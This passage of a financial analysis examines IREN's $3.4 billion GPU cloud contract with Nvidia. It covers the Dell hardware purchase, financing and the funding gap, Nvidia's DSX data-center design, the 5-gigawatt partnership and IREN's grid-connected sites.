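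Prepayment probably does not change the price comparison much. IREN borrowed at 6 percent for the Microsoft GPUs, and at that rate, having the full $1.94 billion early saves it about $116 million a year in interest, or about $0.6 million for each of the 200 megawatts. Adding this to Microsoft's price would bring it to $10.3 million per megawatt per year, still well below the likely price for Nvidia. Prepayment matters more for whether IREN can pay for the machines at all.

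### What the companies have not disclosed

IREN has published the contract's value, length, location and type of hardware, but very little about what happens if something goes wrong. Its May 7 filing has warnings that cover all its customers but no terms specific to Nvidia.

In a typical contract, the customer tests the finished cluster and starts paying once it accepts that the machines work as promised. IREN has not said which tests Nvidia will run or how long Nvidia can take over them. IREN warned investors that the revenue it records may differ from ARR because of testing, commissioning and customer acceptance, according to Pulse 2.0's *IREN*. Each month of delay would postpone about $57 million of revenue, while IREN would already owe Dell for the hardware.

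Termination rights are also undisclosed. IREN warns that customers "may terminate, default on or underperform" their obligations, but does not say under what conditions Nvidia could leave or what it would have to pay. IREN could count on only about $1.4 billion if Nvidia could leave cheaply after two years, but the full $3.4 billion would be fairly safe if Nvidia could leave only after a serious failure by IREN. Large GPU contracts are usually closer to the second case, because lenders would not otherwise finance the hardware.

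A service-level agreement sets out how reliable the service must be and what the provider owes if it falls short. IREN lists its ability to meet such agreements as a risk but gives no targets. A guarantee of 99 percent availability would allow about 88 hours of downtime a year, while 99.9 percent would allow fewer than nine. If Nvidia simply did not pay for lost hours, each percentage point of downtime would cost IREN $6.8 million a year. Many agreements have larger penalties, and repeated failures can let the customer end the contract.

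Without these terms, outsiders cannot tell how IREN and Nvidia have divided the risk. Companies normally keep such terms private, so their absence does not suggest that the contract is weak. IREN is probably in the weaker position if the two disagree, because it depends on Nvidia for its chips as well as for the rent.

### Nvidia's share of the backlog

Nvidia accounted for $3.4 billion (17 percent) of IREN's $20.3 billion backlog in November 2026, and Microsoft for $9.6 billion (47 percent). The remaining $7.2 billion (36 percent) came from AI developers, leading AI laboratories and companies that resell computing, according to 金融界.

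Microsoft and Nvidia account for nearly two-thirds of IREN's backlog, and their credit is strong enough that IREN is very unlikely to go unpaid for that portion if it delivers. The other customers pay higher prices but may be less able to keep paying if demand for AI falls. The backlog had grown 22 percent in a quarter, and Nvidia's share of it will keep shrinking if other customers keep signing contracts.

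Nvidia's part of the backlog was the same in November as when the companies signed in May, so IREN had probably not yet earned anything from the contract. Microsoft's part had begun to fall, from $9.7 billion to $9.6 billion, after IREN handed over the first Horizon building.

In November IREN reported that about 300 megawatts of capacity across its sites was in the last stage of construction. It also pushed back its target of $4 billion in ARR from the end of 2026 to January 2027, and warned that this could slip to the end of February. It blamed changes customers had requested and the timing of suppliers' deliveries. Nvidia's service was never due before 2027, so the delay may not affect it, but the Childress machines also depend on suppliers' deliveries.

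## The $1.6 billion Dell purchase and how IREN pays for its chips

IREN has to buy Nvidia's chips before it can rent them back to Nvidia. On May 19, 2026, its subsidiary IE US Hardware 4 Inc. agreed to buy about $1.6 billion of air-cooled Blackwell systems from Dell. According to IREN, the price includes GPUs, servers, storage, networking and other equipment, plus warranties and assembly. It does not appear to include refitting the halls at Childress.

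Dell will ship the systems in batches, and the subsidiary must pay for each batch within 30 days of shipment. The parent company, IREN Limited, has unconditionally guaranteed these payments, so Dell can collect from the parent if the subsidiary fails to pay. Companies often buy equipment through a subsidiary so that they can later borrow against that equipment alone. The "4" in the subsidiary's name suggests that IREN has done this before.

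IREN said the GPUs would serve its "previously announced" $3.4 billion cloud contract. It did not name Nvidia as the customer in the filing or the press release, which may be why Reuters thought the customer was Dell.

### Dell's place between Nvidia and IREN

Nvidia designs the GPUs, but companies such as Dell do much of the work of building and selling finished servers. Dell combines the GPUs with processors, memory and networking parts, tests the machines, delivers them and handles warranty repairs. IREN pays Dell for the systems, and Dell pays Nvidia for the chips inside them.

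Dell also gives IREN a little credit by letting it pay within 30 days of shipment rather than when it places the order. But 30 days is not long enough to install and test a large cluster. If Dell shipped a quarter of the order, worth $400 million, on January 4, IREN would have to pay by February 3. If installation, testing and Nvidia's acceptance then took until early April, IREN would have paid two months before that quarter of the cluster began earning about $14 million a month.

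### From $3.7 billion to $4.4 billion of ARR

IREN announced the Dell purchase under a headline about its ARR target, which rose from $3.7 billion to $4.4 billion with the Nvidia contract. The new target consisted of $1.9 billion a year from Microsoft, $0.7 billion from Nvidia and $1.8 billion from other GPUs that IREN planned to install in British Columbia and at Childress.

IREN based the $1.8 billion on its own assumptions about which GPUs it would install, how busy they would be and what customers would pay. Earlier that month, it had contracts for only about $0.5 billion of this. The remaining $1.3 billion or so, about 30 percent of the $4.4 billion, was still a forecast. The Dell order supported only the Nvidia part of the $4.4 billion, so it did not make that forecast more certain.

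By August, IREN had signed more customers and reported $4 billion of contracted ARR for its "2026 capacity". This probably excludes Nvidia, whose service starts in 2027. If so, the total including Nvidia was about $4.7 billion, up from a comparable $4.4 billion in May. The capacity operating on August 26 accounted for only $1 billion of ARR.

Even contracted ARR is not a revenue forecast, because GPUs counted as $1 billion of ARR can bring in at most $500 million in a year if they start operating halfway through it. EconoTimes' *IREN Targets More Than $4 Billion in ARR by Jan. 31, 2027* (2026) made IREN's target sound more settled than it is by expanding ARR as "annual recurring revenue", a software term that usually means revenue from subscriptions already in force.

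### How long the Dell purchase takes to pay back

Dividing the $1.6 billion cost by the $680 million a year that Nvidia will pay gives a simple payback period of about 28 months. The same calculation for the Microsoft contract, with $5.8 billion of hardware and $1.94 billion a year of revenue, gives three years.

This leaves out the cost of running the machines. Electricity is the easiest part to estimate. IREN paid a net $0.046 per kilowatt-hour in the quarter to September 2025, according to Zacks, but that was mainly for mining machines, which IREN can switch off when power is expensive. At a more cautious $0.06, running 60 megawatts around the clock would cost about $32 million a year, less than 5 percent of what Nvidia pays.

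Staff, software, repairs and other direct costs are harder to estimate. IREN's AI business had a gross margin of 86 percent in the quarter to September 2026, as 金融界 reported, so direct costs took 14 percent of its revenue. For the Microsoft contract, IREN aimed to keep 85 percent of revenue before interest, tax and depreciation, according to *IREN Limited Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. A similar margin on the Nvidia contract would put running costs at about $100 million a year. Nvidia is paying for a managed service, which needs more staff, so $120 million seems reasonable. That leaves $560 million a year and lengthens the payback to about 2.9 years.

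The interest depends on how IREN raises the money. If it borrowed the full $1.6 billion at 6 percent, the rate on its Microsoft financing, and repaid it in equal annual amounts over five years, it would pay about $380 million a year. Interest would total about $300 million. If IREN instead put all of the $560 million a year toward the loan, it would repay it in 3.2 years, or 3.4 years at 9 percent.

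The table's last assumption is that IREN can sell the hardware after five years for 20 percent of its original price. That price includes installation and warranties, which have no resale value. Newer chips will lower the hardware's value, but a shortage of computing power can keep old chips valuable, as rising rents for H100s have shown.

| Over five years | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Payments from Nvidia | 3,400 |
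| Electricity | −160 |
| Staff, software, repairs and other running costs | −440 |
| Dell hardware | −1,600 |
| Interest at 6 percent | −300 |
| Left without resale | 900 |
| Resale at 20 percent of the purchase price | 320 |
| Left with resale | 1,220 |

On these assumptions, IREN makes money even if the chips are worthless in 2032. Borrowing at 9 percent instead of 6 percent would cost about $160 million more. The example also leaves out tax, building work and head-office costs, which could matter more than the interest rate. The Nvidia contract would supply about 15 percent of the $4.4 billion of ARR, and the same share of IREN's fiscal 2026 overheads would be nearly $70 million a year. Those overheads alone would reduce the $900 million to about $550 million.

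In August, IREN reported a payback period of about two years on recent three-year contracts, which it calculates by dividing the cost of the GPUs and related equipment by yearly revenue minus direct costs. The same method gives 2.9 years for the earlier Nvidia contract.

A contract with a faster payback can guarantee less profit. For each $100 of hardware, a three-year contract with a two-year payback brings in $150 after direct costs, while the Nvidia contract brings in $175 over five years. But the shorter contract leaves IREN with newer chips to rent out again, and those chips need to earn only $25 over the next two years to match the Nvidia contract. IREN would do better with the shorter contract unless rents fell very sharply.

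### Borrowing against chips and contracts

IREN's $3.6 billion financing for the Microsoft contract, which closed on May 29, 2026, shows how lenders fund GPUs. GPUs are awkward collateral because they lose value quickly and at an unpredictable rate. Lenders therefore rely mainly on the customer's promise to pay rent and treat the chips as secondary security.

IREN set up a separate company to borrow the money. The lenders have a claim on the GPUs and the income from the Microsoft contract, but IREN, as the parent company, gives only a limited guarantee. In such arrangements, the parent might promise to finish the project or cover certain costs without promising to repay the whole loan. If the project failed, the lenders would have much less claim on IREN's other sites than if IREN had borrowed the money itself. Dell is better protected against nonpayment because IREN's guarantee of the hardware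 purchase is unconditional.

Part of the financing is a delayed-draw term loan, which lets IREN borrow in stages as it needs to pay for equipment. In February, IREN's chief financial officer, Anthony Lewis, said Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan would provide such a loan, to be fully repaid over five years, MarketBeat reported. If IREN needed only $900 million for the first six months, drawing that amount instead of the full $3.6 billion would save about $81 million in interest at a 6 percent annual rate, minus any fee for keeping the rest available.

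The other part is notes that IREN sold privately to investors at a fixed rate of 5.96 percent. The average rate across the loan and the notes is 6.0 percent before fees. The financing and Microsoft's advance payment together cover 96 percent of the $5.8 billion cost of the GPUs and related equipment, so IREN has to find only about $0.25 billion elsewhere.

The terms also include a debt-service test, which compares the cash a project generates with the interest and principal due. Lenders often stop a borrower from passing cash to its parent if that ratio falls too low. Repaying the $3.6 billion in equal payments over five years would cost about $855 million a year, including interest. If running costs took 15 percent of Microsoft's $1.94 billion a year, the project would have $1.65 billion left, or 1.9 times its annual debt payments.

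The project brings in less cash in the later years, because Microsoft then recovers its $1.94 billion advance as a credit. If the credit is spread evenly over the last three years, it would cut Microsoft's cash payments by about $650 million a year. The project would then generate about $1 billion a year after running costs, only 1.2 times the loan payments. The lenders may have arranged for IREN to repay more in the first two years for this reason. In its later years, the contract will provide much less spare cash for new data centers than its annual revenue suggests.

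### Why some GPU loans cost more

IREN pays more to borrow when its customers have weaker credit. In August it announced $2.8 billion of GPU financing for customers without an investment-grade credit rating. Of this, $2.4 billion was for its Mackenzie site in British Columbia, half as a loan and half as notes (Blue Owl, 2026). Blue Owl, an investment firm that lends its clients' money, led the financing, and the bond manager PIMCO took part.

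The interest rate is 9 percent, three percentage points more than on the Microsoft financing. On $2.4 billion, that difference costs IREN $72 million a year. The debt also comes due sooner, two and a half years after the lenders provide the funds, according to 金融界's *Blue Owl(OWL.US)联手PIMCO，为IREN(IREN.US)量身定制24亿美元GPU融资* (2026).

Kurt Tenenbaum, a senior managing director at Blue Owl, described the financing as a mix of equipment finance and direct lending to IREN. This suggests the lenders looked closely at IREN's finances as well as the chips and the customers. They probably had to, because a young AI company is much more likely than Microsoft to stop paying.

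The Mackenzie package covers 90 percent of the cost of the GPUs, which implies that they cost about $2.7 billion in total. If the customers at Mackenzie are prepaying 45 to 55 percent of GPU costs, like other recent customers, IREN will receive another $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion from them. It would then have roughly $1 billion more than it needs for the chips, which it could spend on buildings.

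This financing lets IREN expand quickly, but it must repay the lenders within a few years while supplying computing that customers have already partly paid for. If the GPUs start late or break down often, IREN could owe large loan payments with too little new cash coming in.

One new customer has gone further and agreed to prepay about 90 percent of the cost of its chips, according to *IREN Says New AI Cloud Customers Are Prepaying 90% of the Chips* (Ehsan, 2026). This customer is providing much of the financing that a bank otherwise would. It probably accepts the risk because computing is scarce and paying in advance secures it a place in the queue. For IREN, the money is likely to be cheaper than a 9 percent loan, though it may have charged the customer less in return.

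### How IREN is paying for the Dell order

IREN has not identified a loan for the Dell purchase. When it announced the order in May, it said it was "advancing GPU financing", in line with its earlier purchases. Lenders had often covered a large part of the cost of those purchases. In August 2025, for example, IREN obtained a second round of GPU financing that covered 100 percent of the hardware price.

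The financings that IREN listed in August 2026 do not seem to cover the Dell order. The $3.6 billion is for the Microsoft contract, and the $2.8 billion is for customers without investment-grade ratings, whereas Nvidia's credit is excellent. In December, EconoTimes reported that IREN had the contracts and funding for its target of more than $4 billion in ARR, subject to conditions. But that target probably excludes the Nvidia contract, so the funding may not cover the Dell order either.

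IREN could have paid the whole bill from the $5.9 billion of unrestricted cash it held on June 30, much of it raised in the weeks around the Dell agreement. It could also borrow against the Nvidia contract later to replace the cash it had used. Lenders should be willing, because Nvidia is about as likely to pay as Microsoft. If IREN got the same 6 percent rate rather than the 9 percent on the Mackenzie package, it would save about $160 million in interest over five years.

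The interest rate on a loan for the Dell purchase would depend partly on Nvidia's rights to end the cloud contract early, which have not been disclosed. If IREN borrowed the full $1.6 billion over five years at 6 percent, with equal payments, it would still owe about $1 billion after two years.

### Convertible notes and new shares

GPU loans supplied a fairly small part of IREN's funding in the year to June 2026. Most of the funding came from investors who bought its shares or lent it money that could later be converted into shares.

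On May 14, 2026, IREN issued $3 billion of convertible notes that pay 1 percent interest and fall due in 2033 (IREN, 2026). If a $1,000 note can be exchanged for 12 shares, for example, an investor gains by converting when the share price is above about $83. Otherwise, the investor can wait for repayment in cash.

Investors accept such low interest because they can convert the notes into shares. IREN pays $30 million a year on the $3 billion, whereas it would pay $270 million at the 9 percent rate on the Mackenzie package. If investors convert, existing shareholders will own a smaller part of the company. In the quarter of the sale, IREN also spent $197 million on capped calls, options that offset some of this dilution up to a set share price. Spread over seven years, they add about $28 million a year and nearly double the cost of the notes.

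The table shows IREN's main sources and uses of cash in fiscal 2026. It leaves out smaller items, so the two sides do not match exactly.

| Source | Billions of dollars | Use | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible notes | 6.3 | Land, buildings and other property | 3.0 |
| New shares | 4.7 | Computer hardware | 1.3 |
| Operations, mostly prepayments | 2.1 | Retiring older convertible notes | 1.6 |
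| GPU loans | 0.9 | Capped calls | 0.4 |
| | | Increase in cash | 7.1 |

IREN raised $11 billion from convertible notes and new shares but had capital spending of only about $4.3 billion, because it was building up cash for much larger purchases. Over the year, its debt rose from under $1 billion to $7.6 billion, and the amount it owed suppliers and others rose from $144 million to $1.8 billion. Some of that $1.8 billion is probably for equipment and construction work it had already received.

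### The $6 billion gap

In August, IREN forecast that it would spend $25 billion to $30 billion in the fiscal year to June 2027, six to seven times what it had spent the year before. Its shares fell nearly 13 percent the next day, and 金融界 attributed the fall to the forecast.

IREN's building plans account for most of the sum. It aimed to expand from 0.3 gigawatts of IT power at the end of 2026 to 0.8 gigawatts a year later. At the $29 million per IT megawatt it is paying for the Microsoft hardware, equipment for the extra 500 megawatts would cost about $14.5 billion. The fiscal year also includes bills for capacity due in 2026, and IREN needs buildings, cooling systems and substations as well.

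At the time, IREN said it had $14 billion available from cash, committed GPU loans and customer prepayments. This roughly matches its published figures: $7.6 billion of cash at the end of June (including restricted cash), perhaps $2.7 billion still to draw for the Microsoft contract, the $2.8 billion of new GPU financing, and prepayments for the rest. That left IREN $11 billion to $16 billion short of its full spending plan.

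By November, IREN's remaining spending for the fiscal year was $15 billion, and it had yet to find funding for $6 billion of that. Ehsan noted this gap alongside IREN's falling cash and rising debt. The gap was much smaller than the shortfall in August, but the August and November figures are hard to reconcile.

If IREN still intended to spend $25 billion to $30 billion over the full year, it must have spent $10 billion to $15 billion between July and September. That seems very unlikely, because it had spent about $2 billion in the previous quarter, and $10 billion would have used up most of the money it had available in August. If it spent $3 billion to $5 billion instead, the new total for the year would be $18 billion to $20 billion, at least $5 billion below the original forecast.

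The most likely explanation is that IREN has moved some purchases past June 30, 2027. At Microsoft's hardware cost, delaying 100 IT megawatts by a few weeks at the end of June would move $2.9 billion into the next fiscal year. The company had also pushed back its ARR target by a month or two, which fits somewhat later spending. IREN may also have counted the two figures differently, for example by leaving out chips that customers pay for in advance. If IREN has only delayed the spending, it will still need the money but will have longer to raise it.

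The $6 billion is a gap in IREN's funding plan, not an overdue bill. IREN can postpone a data center that has no customer yet, but it can't easily postpone hardware ordered for a customer with a delivery date. It can also ask new customers for larger prepayments, borrow more against GPUs, or sell more shares and convertible notes. If Nvidia exercised its entire share option, the proceeds would cover only about a third of the gap.

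## Nvidia's DSX design and the 5-gigawatt target

IREN's $6 billion gap includes only spending until June 2027, and the 5-gigawatt plan would cost far more. The companies want the sites in that plan to follow DSX, Nvidia's reference design for AI data centers. A reference design is a set of specifications and drawings that a builder can copy or adapt. Nvidia provides the design and related software, but the operator must find the land, put up the building and buy the machines.

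Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, introduced DSX at a conference in Washington in October 2025. Mills wrote in *NVIDIA Launches Omniverse DSX Blueprint* that Nvidia had validated the design at a research center in Manassas, Virginia, and that it suited sites from 100 megawatts to several gigawatts. The first version was for Blackwell GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces reference design for gargantuan gigawatt scale Omniverse DSX data centers* reported that support for Vera Rubin, the next generation, would come later.

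Each GPU generation has its own version of the DSX design, which covers the building's structure as well as the equipment inside, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia DSX gives infrastructure builds a formula to create AI factories*. NVIDIA (2026) released the Rubin version on March 16, seven weeks before the IREN announcement, so no operator could have had much experience with it by then.

### What the design specifies

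Nvidia gives the full drawings only to partners but publishes a summary, *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview*, based on a guide from August 2026. The summary's example site has four computing halls in a 972,500-square-foot building on 157 acres. The halls hold 1,536 racks of 72 GPUs each, or 110,592 GPUs. The site uses about 263 megawatts, including cooling.

The design repeats one building block, which Nvidia calls a scalable unit. In the example, each unit has 16 racks with a total of 1,152 GPUs and uses 2.5 megawatts. An operator can start with a few units and add more as it gets more power and customers.

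Electricity reaches the site at more than 100,000 volts, and a substation lowers it to 34,500 volts. The GPUs and the central network have separate supplies. Batteries and generators keep the network running in a power cut, but the main GPU load has no uninterruptible power supply, so a training run might stop and restart from its last saved copy. Leaving out this backup equipment saves a lot of money, though some customers will want more protection.

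Liquid at up to 45°C (113°F) cools the GPUs, which can run much hotter than that. On a 35°C day, fans blowing outside air can cool liquid at 45°C, while liquid at 20°C would need refrigeration. The fans also evaporate no water, which matters in dry parts of Texas.

All the halls connect to a central network so that their GPUs can work as one cluster, and each fiber link can be no longer than 500 meters. If a single-story building would make the links too long, Nvidia suggests arranging its parts in an H shape.

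### Planning and running a site

At the density of Nvidia's example site, the first phase of Sweetwater 1, with 200 megawatts for the computers, would hold at least 80 scalable units, or about 92,000 GPUs. Nvidia offers the network in fixed sizes, including 64 and 128 units, and tells builders whose plans fall between two sizes to choose the larger. IREN would have to buy a 128-unit network before it needed all of it, or stop at 64 units until it was ready to expand.

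Engineers would next use a set of tools called DSX Sim to build a digital twin, a detailed computer model of the site. Equipment makers such as Siemens and Schneider Electric supply digital models of their products. The engineers can then test what happens if a pump fails on the hottest day of the year, and move a pipe in the model before anyone installs it. The neocloud CoreWeave uses one of these tools to rehearse running a cluster before the hardware arrives.

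For construction, the operator can order modules that suppliers have built and tested in a factory. Nvidia extended this approach in October 2026 with the DSX POD, which *Nvidia's Berlin GTC* (Patrizio, 2026) described as a factory-built, modular data center. Foxconn will make the first ones in Houston, and Nvidia says customers can install them at prepared sites in as little as 14 days. Preparing the site, including the grid connection, can still take years.

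Once the site is running, DSX Exchange passes information between the computers and the building's power and cooling systems. If a cooling unit begins to fail, for instance, the operator's software could move jobs to another hall before the GPUs overheat.

MaxLPS, the successor to the Boost and Max-Q tools, limits and smooths GPUs' power use so that an operator can install more of them within a fixed amount of power. A cautious operator otherwise reserves enough electricity for every GPU to run at its maximum, although they rarely all do so at once. Nvidia's standard design has 18 scalable units per hall, and the MaxLPS version has 24.

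The example site has 24 units in each hall, so its GPU count already relies on MaxLPS. Without MaxLPS, the site would have about 83,000 GPUs instead of 110,592. Nvidia rates its racks at 198 to 330 kilowatts each. Even at the lowest rating, the site's 1,536 racks would need 304 megawatts, but it has only 240 megawatts for the racks and their cooling.

Nvidia now advertises up to 40 percent more GPUs for the same power, but this does not mean 40 percent more computing. Suppose an operator replaces 100 GPUs with 140 and runs each at 71 percent of the original power. If each GPU still does 85 percent of the original work, the site does 19 percent more computing. This makes sense when power is scarcer than money for GPUs, though Nvidia sells more GPUs either way.

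DSX Flex adjusts a site's power use to the needs of the grid. When the grid is short of electricity, the operator can switch to batteries or delay less urgent jobs, although an AI customer with a deadline may not be willing to wait. The British company Nscale cut the power use of its GPUs by 25 percent in an early test, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Pushes Beyond Data Centers Into Energy, Robotics, and Quantum* (2026).

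### What "DSX-aligned" requires

Nvidia has not published a definition of "DSX-aligned" or a test for whether a site qualifies. In its guidance, the company tells partners they can adopt only the parts of the design that suit them. A site with every DSX component could fairly be called aligned, but perhaps so could one that followed only the cooling and power specifications.

Nvidia does have several narrower approvals:

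| Approval | What it covers |
|---|---|
| DSX Ready | Products and solutions for AI data centers |
| AI Cloud-Ready | Software for running an AI cloud |
| Exemplar Cloud | Performance of a working GPU cluster |
| DGX-Ready | Data centers that can house Nvidia's DGX servers |

IREN obtained Exemplar Cloud status for the GB300 systems at Horizon 1, its first building for Microsoft. The status is evidence that IREN can run Nvidia hardware well, but it does not show that the building follows DSX.

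Nvidia's DGX-Ready program is the closest thing to a certificate for a building. Uptime Institute's *What makes a data center DGX-Ready?* (2025) found that Nvidia had certified 38 companies' facilities since 2019. The program checks whether a site meets the technical needs of Nvidia's servers but does not assess its broader design or resilience.

DGX and DSX are easy to confuse. DGX refers to Nvidia's own server systems, while DSX covers the whole data center. IREN's co-chief executive, Daniel Roberts, used both names on the May 7 results call, describing "DSX-aligned" infrastructure "alongside DGX environments", according to the official transcript IREN filed the next day.

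A company can use Nvidia GPUs without following DSX. It can buy servers from Dell, put them in a building of its own design and choose its own cooling, as IREN is doing for its cloud contract with Nvidia. Those air-cooled machines will go into old mining halls at Childress, whereas the published DSX design is for liquid-cooled racks in purpose-built halls. Roberts called the cloud contract the "first step" in the partnership, but fulfilling it will not show whether IREN can build a large DSX site.

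Sweetwater 1 should be a better test. In IREN's *Q4 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Roberts said IREN had developed its design with Nvidia and would reuse it at later sites in Texas, Oklahoma and South Australia. By August the first building was under construction.

### What the companies promised

NVIDIA and IREN wrote in their joint release (NVIDIA, 2026) that they "intend to support deployment of up to 5 gigawatts" of DSX-aligned infrastructure "over time", wording that leaves them room to do less.

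"Intend" describes a plan, which either company can change. "Support" could mean money, chips, engineering advice or introductions to customers, and the companies do not say who will provide what. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so 500 megawatts would be consistent with the sentence. "Over time" sets no deadline. The companies also refer to IREN's "pipeline", which can include sites where construction has not started.

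The release mentions no purchase order or reserved supply of GPUs. Nvidia could not use this sentence to demand the other 4 gigawatts if IREN built only 1, and IREN could not use it to demand delivery if Nvidia sent scarce chips to another customer. The companies may have made firmer agreements in private, but a company would usually want to tell investors about a guaranteed supply of chips.

The companies expect Sweetwater to be the flagship, but they do not commit to finishing the campus or to building there first. IREN had already issued the share option, but nothing else in the release had happened yet. The option does not seem to depend on DSX, because Roberts said it vests as IREN deploys Nvidia GPUs, up to 600,000, and mentioned no requirement for the buildings.

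American securities law gives companies considerable protection when they label a statement as forward-looking and warn of the risks, as both did here. Shareholders would probably struggle to win a lawsuit based only on IREN missing the 5-gigawatt target. They would have a stronger case if they could show that the companies never intended to do what they announced.

The plan may still be sincere, since companies rarely sign contracts for data centers they may build in the 2030s, and IREN is already spending heavily on Sweetwater. But investors should value the 5 gigawatts as a distant opportunity rather than as an order.

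### What 5 gigawatts would cost

IREN has not published a cost for the full plan, but its other figures allow an estimate. It gets about 200 megawatts of IT power from every 300 megawatts of grid power, so 5 gigawatts from the grid would supply about 3,330 megawatts of IT power. Roberts said in August that GPUs make up roughly two-thirds of the cost of a data center and its computers.

The hardware for the Microsoft contract cost $29 million per IT megawatt, and the building brings the total to about $43.5 million. IREN's finance chief, Anthony Lewis, expected costs for current and new projects to rise by 15 to 20 percent, which would bring the total to between $50 million and $52 million.

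IREN's recent three-year contracts imply a similar figure. They have rents above $20 million per IT megawatt and a payback of about two years. If direct costs take 14 percent of revenue, as in IREN's latest results, the equipment costs about $34 million per megawatt.

| Basis for the estimate | Computing equipment per IT megawatt | Total per IT megawatt | Total for 5 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
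| Microsoft hardware price | $29 million | $43.5 million | $145 billion |
| Microsoft price plus 15–20% | $33–35 million | $50–52 million | $167–174 billion |
| Recent rents and two-year payback | $34 million | $52 million | $172 billion |

A reasonable estimate is therefore $170 billion, or $34 billion per gigawatt of grid power. If the companies meant 5 gigawatts for the computers alone, the cost would be about $255 billion. Both figures exclude electricity, interest and the cost of replacing outdated GPUs. Rubin systems may also cost more per megawatt than the Blackwell systems used for these estimates.

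The $170 billion is about 240 times IREN's fiscal 2026 revenue and about 20 times its market value in early November, which was roughly $8.6 billion. That value is based on a share price of $21.64, from InTickers' *IREN Limited (IREN) Stock Analysis*, and about 400 million shares, the number implied by the quarterly loss per share that 金融界 reported. The share price had fallen by almost two-thirds since the day after the Nvidia announcement. Raising even $10 billion by selling new shares at $21.64 would more than double the number of shares.

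An analyst asked on the May call how IREN would pay for the 5 gigawatts. Roberts replied that IREN would not need all the money at once, because construction would take years and each finished site would help pay for the next. Roberts added that the companies were discussing "other support mechanisms" besides the share option, in case IREN needed them, but gave no details.

By August, Roberts had expanded his argument, saying that lenders were covering 90 percent of the cost of some GPUs and that customers were also prepaying about half of that cost. For every $100 that IREN spends on a site, about $67 goes to computers and $33 to the building. On those terms, loans would provide $60 and prepayments $33, leaving IREN to pay $7.

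That $7 in every $100 comes to about $11 billion on $170 billion, still more than IREN's market value. IREN could reduce it by borrowing against its buildings, which carried no debt in August. But the calculation assumes that for many years lenders and customers will stay as generous as they were in a severe shortage of computing. Timing is also a problem, because IREN has to order steel and transformers a year or two before a site opens, often before any customer has prepaid.

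The full 5 gigawatts would bring in about $73 billion a year in revenue at the $22 million per IT megawatt that IREN reported in November for new five-year contracts. The plan could pay for itself if rents stayed near that level, but they may well fall by the time IREN finishes, because high rents encourage many other companies to build.

### Why each company wants the plan

Customers can't use more GPUs without enough electricity, so helping to develop powered sites should increase Nvidia's sales. In August 2026 Nvidia took a stake in Cloverleaf Infrastructure, its third investment in a land and power company in quick succession (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia buys into a third land and power company this month*). If IREN spent $170 billion, about $113 billion would go on computing equipment, and Nvidia would probably receive most of that.

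A common design should also help Nvidia's customers open their sites sooner. When every operator has its own cooling and wiring, Nvidia and its suppliers have to solve many of the same problems for each one. A successful site at Sweetwater would give Nvidia a working example to show the next customer.

IREN gets engineering help and a close relationship with Nvidia, whose chips it depends on. It may also get customers. Roberts said in May that "you don't need a sales team in this market", particularly with Nvidia making introductions. Nvidia knows which AI companies are looking for computing, often before they have chosen a provider, so its introductions may be worth more to IREN than the design itself.

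The direct savings from DSX look modest so far. Kent Draper, IREN's chief commercial officer, said that running chips at higher temperatures would leave more power for the computers, but described such gains as "around the edges". Still, if IREN could free even 10 more megawatts for computers at Sweetwater, it could earn about $220 million more a year at the current rent of $22 million per megawatt, once it had bought the extra GPUs.

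### Depending on one supplier

The main drawback for IREN is that buying from other suppliers becomes harder. Nvidia decides how much power its racks need and how operators must cool them, and IREN has to design buildings years before it knows every detail of the chips that will go inside. Dina reported that Rubin systems come only with liquid cooling. IREN's air-cooled halls would therefore need new cooling to house them. IREN has decided to convert its Canal Flats site in British Columbia to liquid cooling.

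IREN says it is designing Sweetwater for several generations of GPUs and for a new 800-volt power system. This should reduce the risk of expensive rebuilding, but the plans still rely on Nvidia's expectations about its own products. If Nvidia changes its product plans, IREN will have to adapt or accept older chips that may earn less.

IREN could adapt much of a DSX site for other companies' AI chips, which also need power, liquid cooling and fast networks. Much of the DSX software is open source, according to Nvidia's documentation, and operators can replace parts of it.

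The commercial ties would be harder to replace. Nvidia designs the chips IREN uses, rents computing from it and introduces it to customers. An operator normally gets better prices by threatening to buy from a competitor, but IREN could lose Nvidia as a customer and a source of introductions if it did that. If a rival chip offered the same computing for 20 percent less, IREN might still hesitate to switch.

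Nvidia has much less reason to depend on IREN. Nscale and the equipment maker Caterpillar are planning a multi-gigawatt DSX site in West Virginia, and other operators are using parts of the design. Tom's Hardware described DSX as a way for newcomers to build AI data centers without much experience. That could weaken one of IREN's main selling points, its skill in designing and building sites quickly. If anyone can buy a proven design and factory-built modules, IREN's most valuable asset will be its grid connections, which competitors can't buy in the same way.

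## IREN's sites, grid connections and construction record

IREN has many grid connections, which take years to obtain, but most do not yet supply a working AI data center. At the end of September 2026, the company was operating 93 megawatts of IT capacity, according to 金融界. It also had 0.8 gigawatts under construction and more than 5 gigawatts of secured power.

The 5 gigawatts in IREN's plan with Nvidia is grid power, enough for about 3,330 megawatts of IT power. IREN was operating 93 megawatts of IT power, less than 3 percent of that. Finishing the 0.8 gigawatts would raise the share to about a quarter. The 0.8 gigawatts probably includes the 93 megawatts, because it matches IREN's target for total IT power at the end of 2027.

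### How the sites add up to 5 gigawatts

IREN added a 1.6-gigawatt site in Oklahoma in February 2026, bringing its portfolio to 4.5 gigawatts, according to StatementDog's *IREN Ltd (IREN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Nostrum's Spanish sites raised the total to 5 gigawatts in May. The table shows capacity in grid megawatts.

| Site | Location | Megawatts | Grid connection | Next expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
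| Prince George, Mackenzie, Canal Flats | British Columbia | 160 | Live | More liquid-cooled GPUs in 2027 |
| Childress | Texas | 750 | Live | Horizon 2–4 around the turn of the year; Horizon 5–6 later in 2027 |
| Sweetwater 1 | Texas | 1,400 | Substation live since spring 2026 | First 300 megawatts in late 2027 |
| Sweetwater 2 | Texas | 600 | Secured, with a conditional place in a state grid study | From 2028 |
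| Kiowa | Oklahoma | 1,600 | Secured | From 2028 |
| Nostrum sites, including Badajoz | Spain | 490 | Secured | 2028 or later |
| **Total in May 2026** | | **5,000** | | |
| Bundey | South Australia | 800 | Agreement signed June 2026, approvals pending | Power from 2028 |
| **Total with Bundey** | | **5,800** | | |

The 5 gigawatts that Nvidia and IREN announced did not include IREN's Australian projects. In its May 7 filing, IREN listed them separately, as still "advancing toward connection agreement". It signed the connection agreement for Bundey four weeks later and has since described its portfolio as "more than 5 gigawatts".

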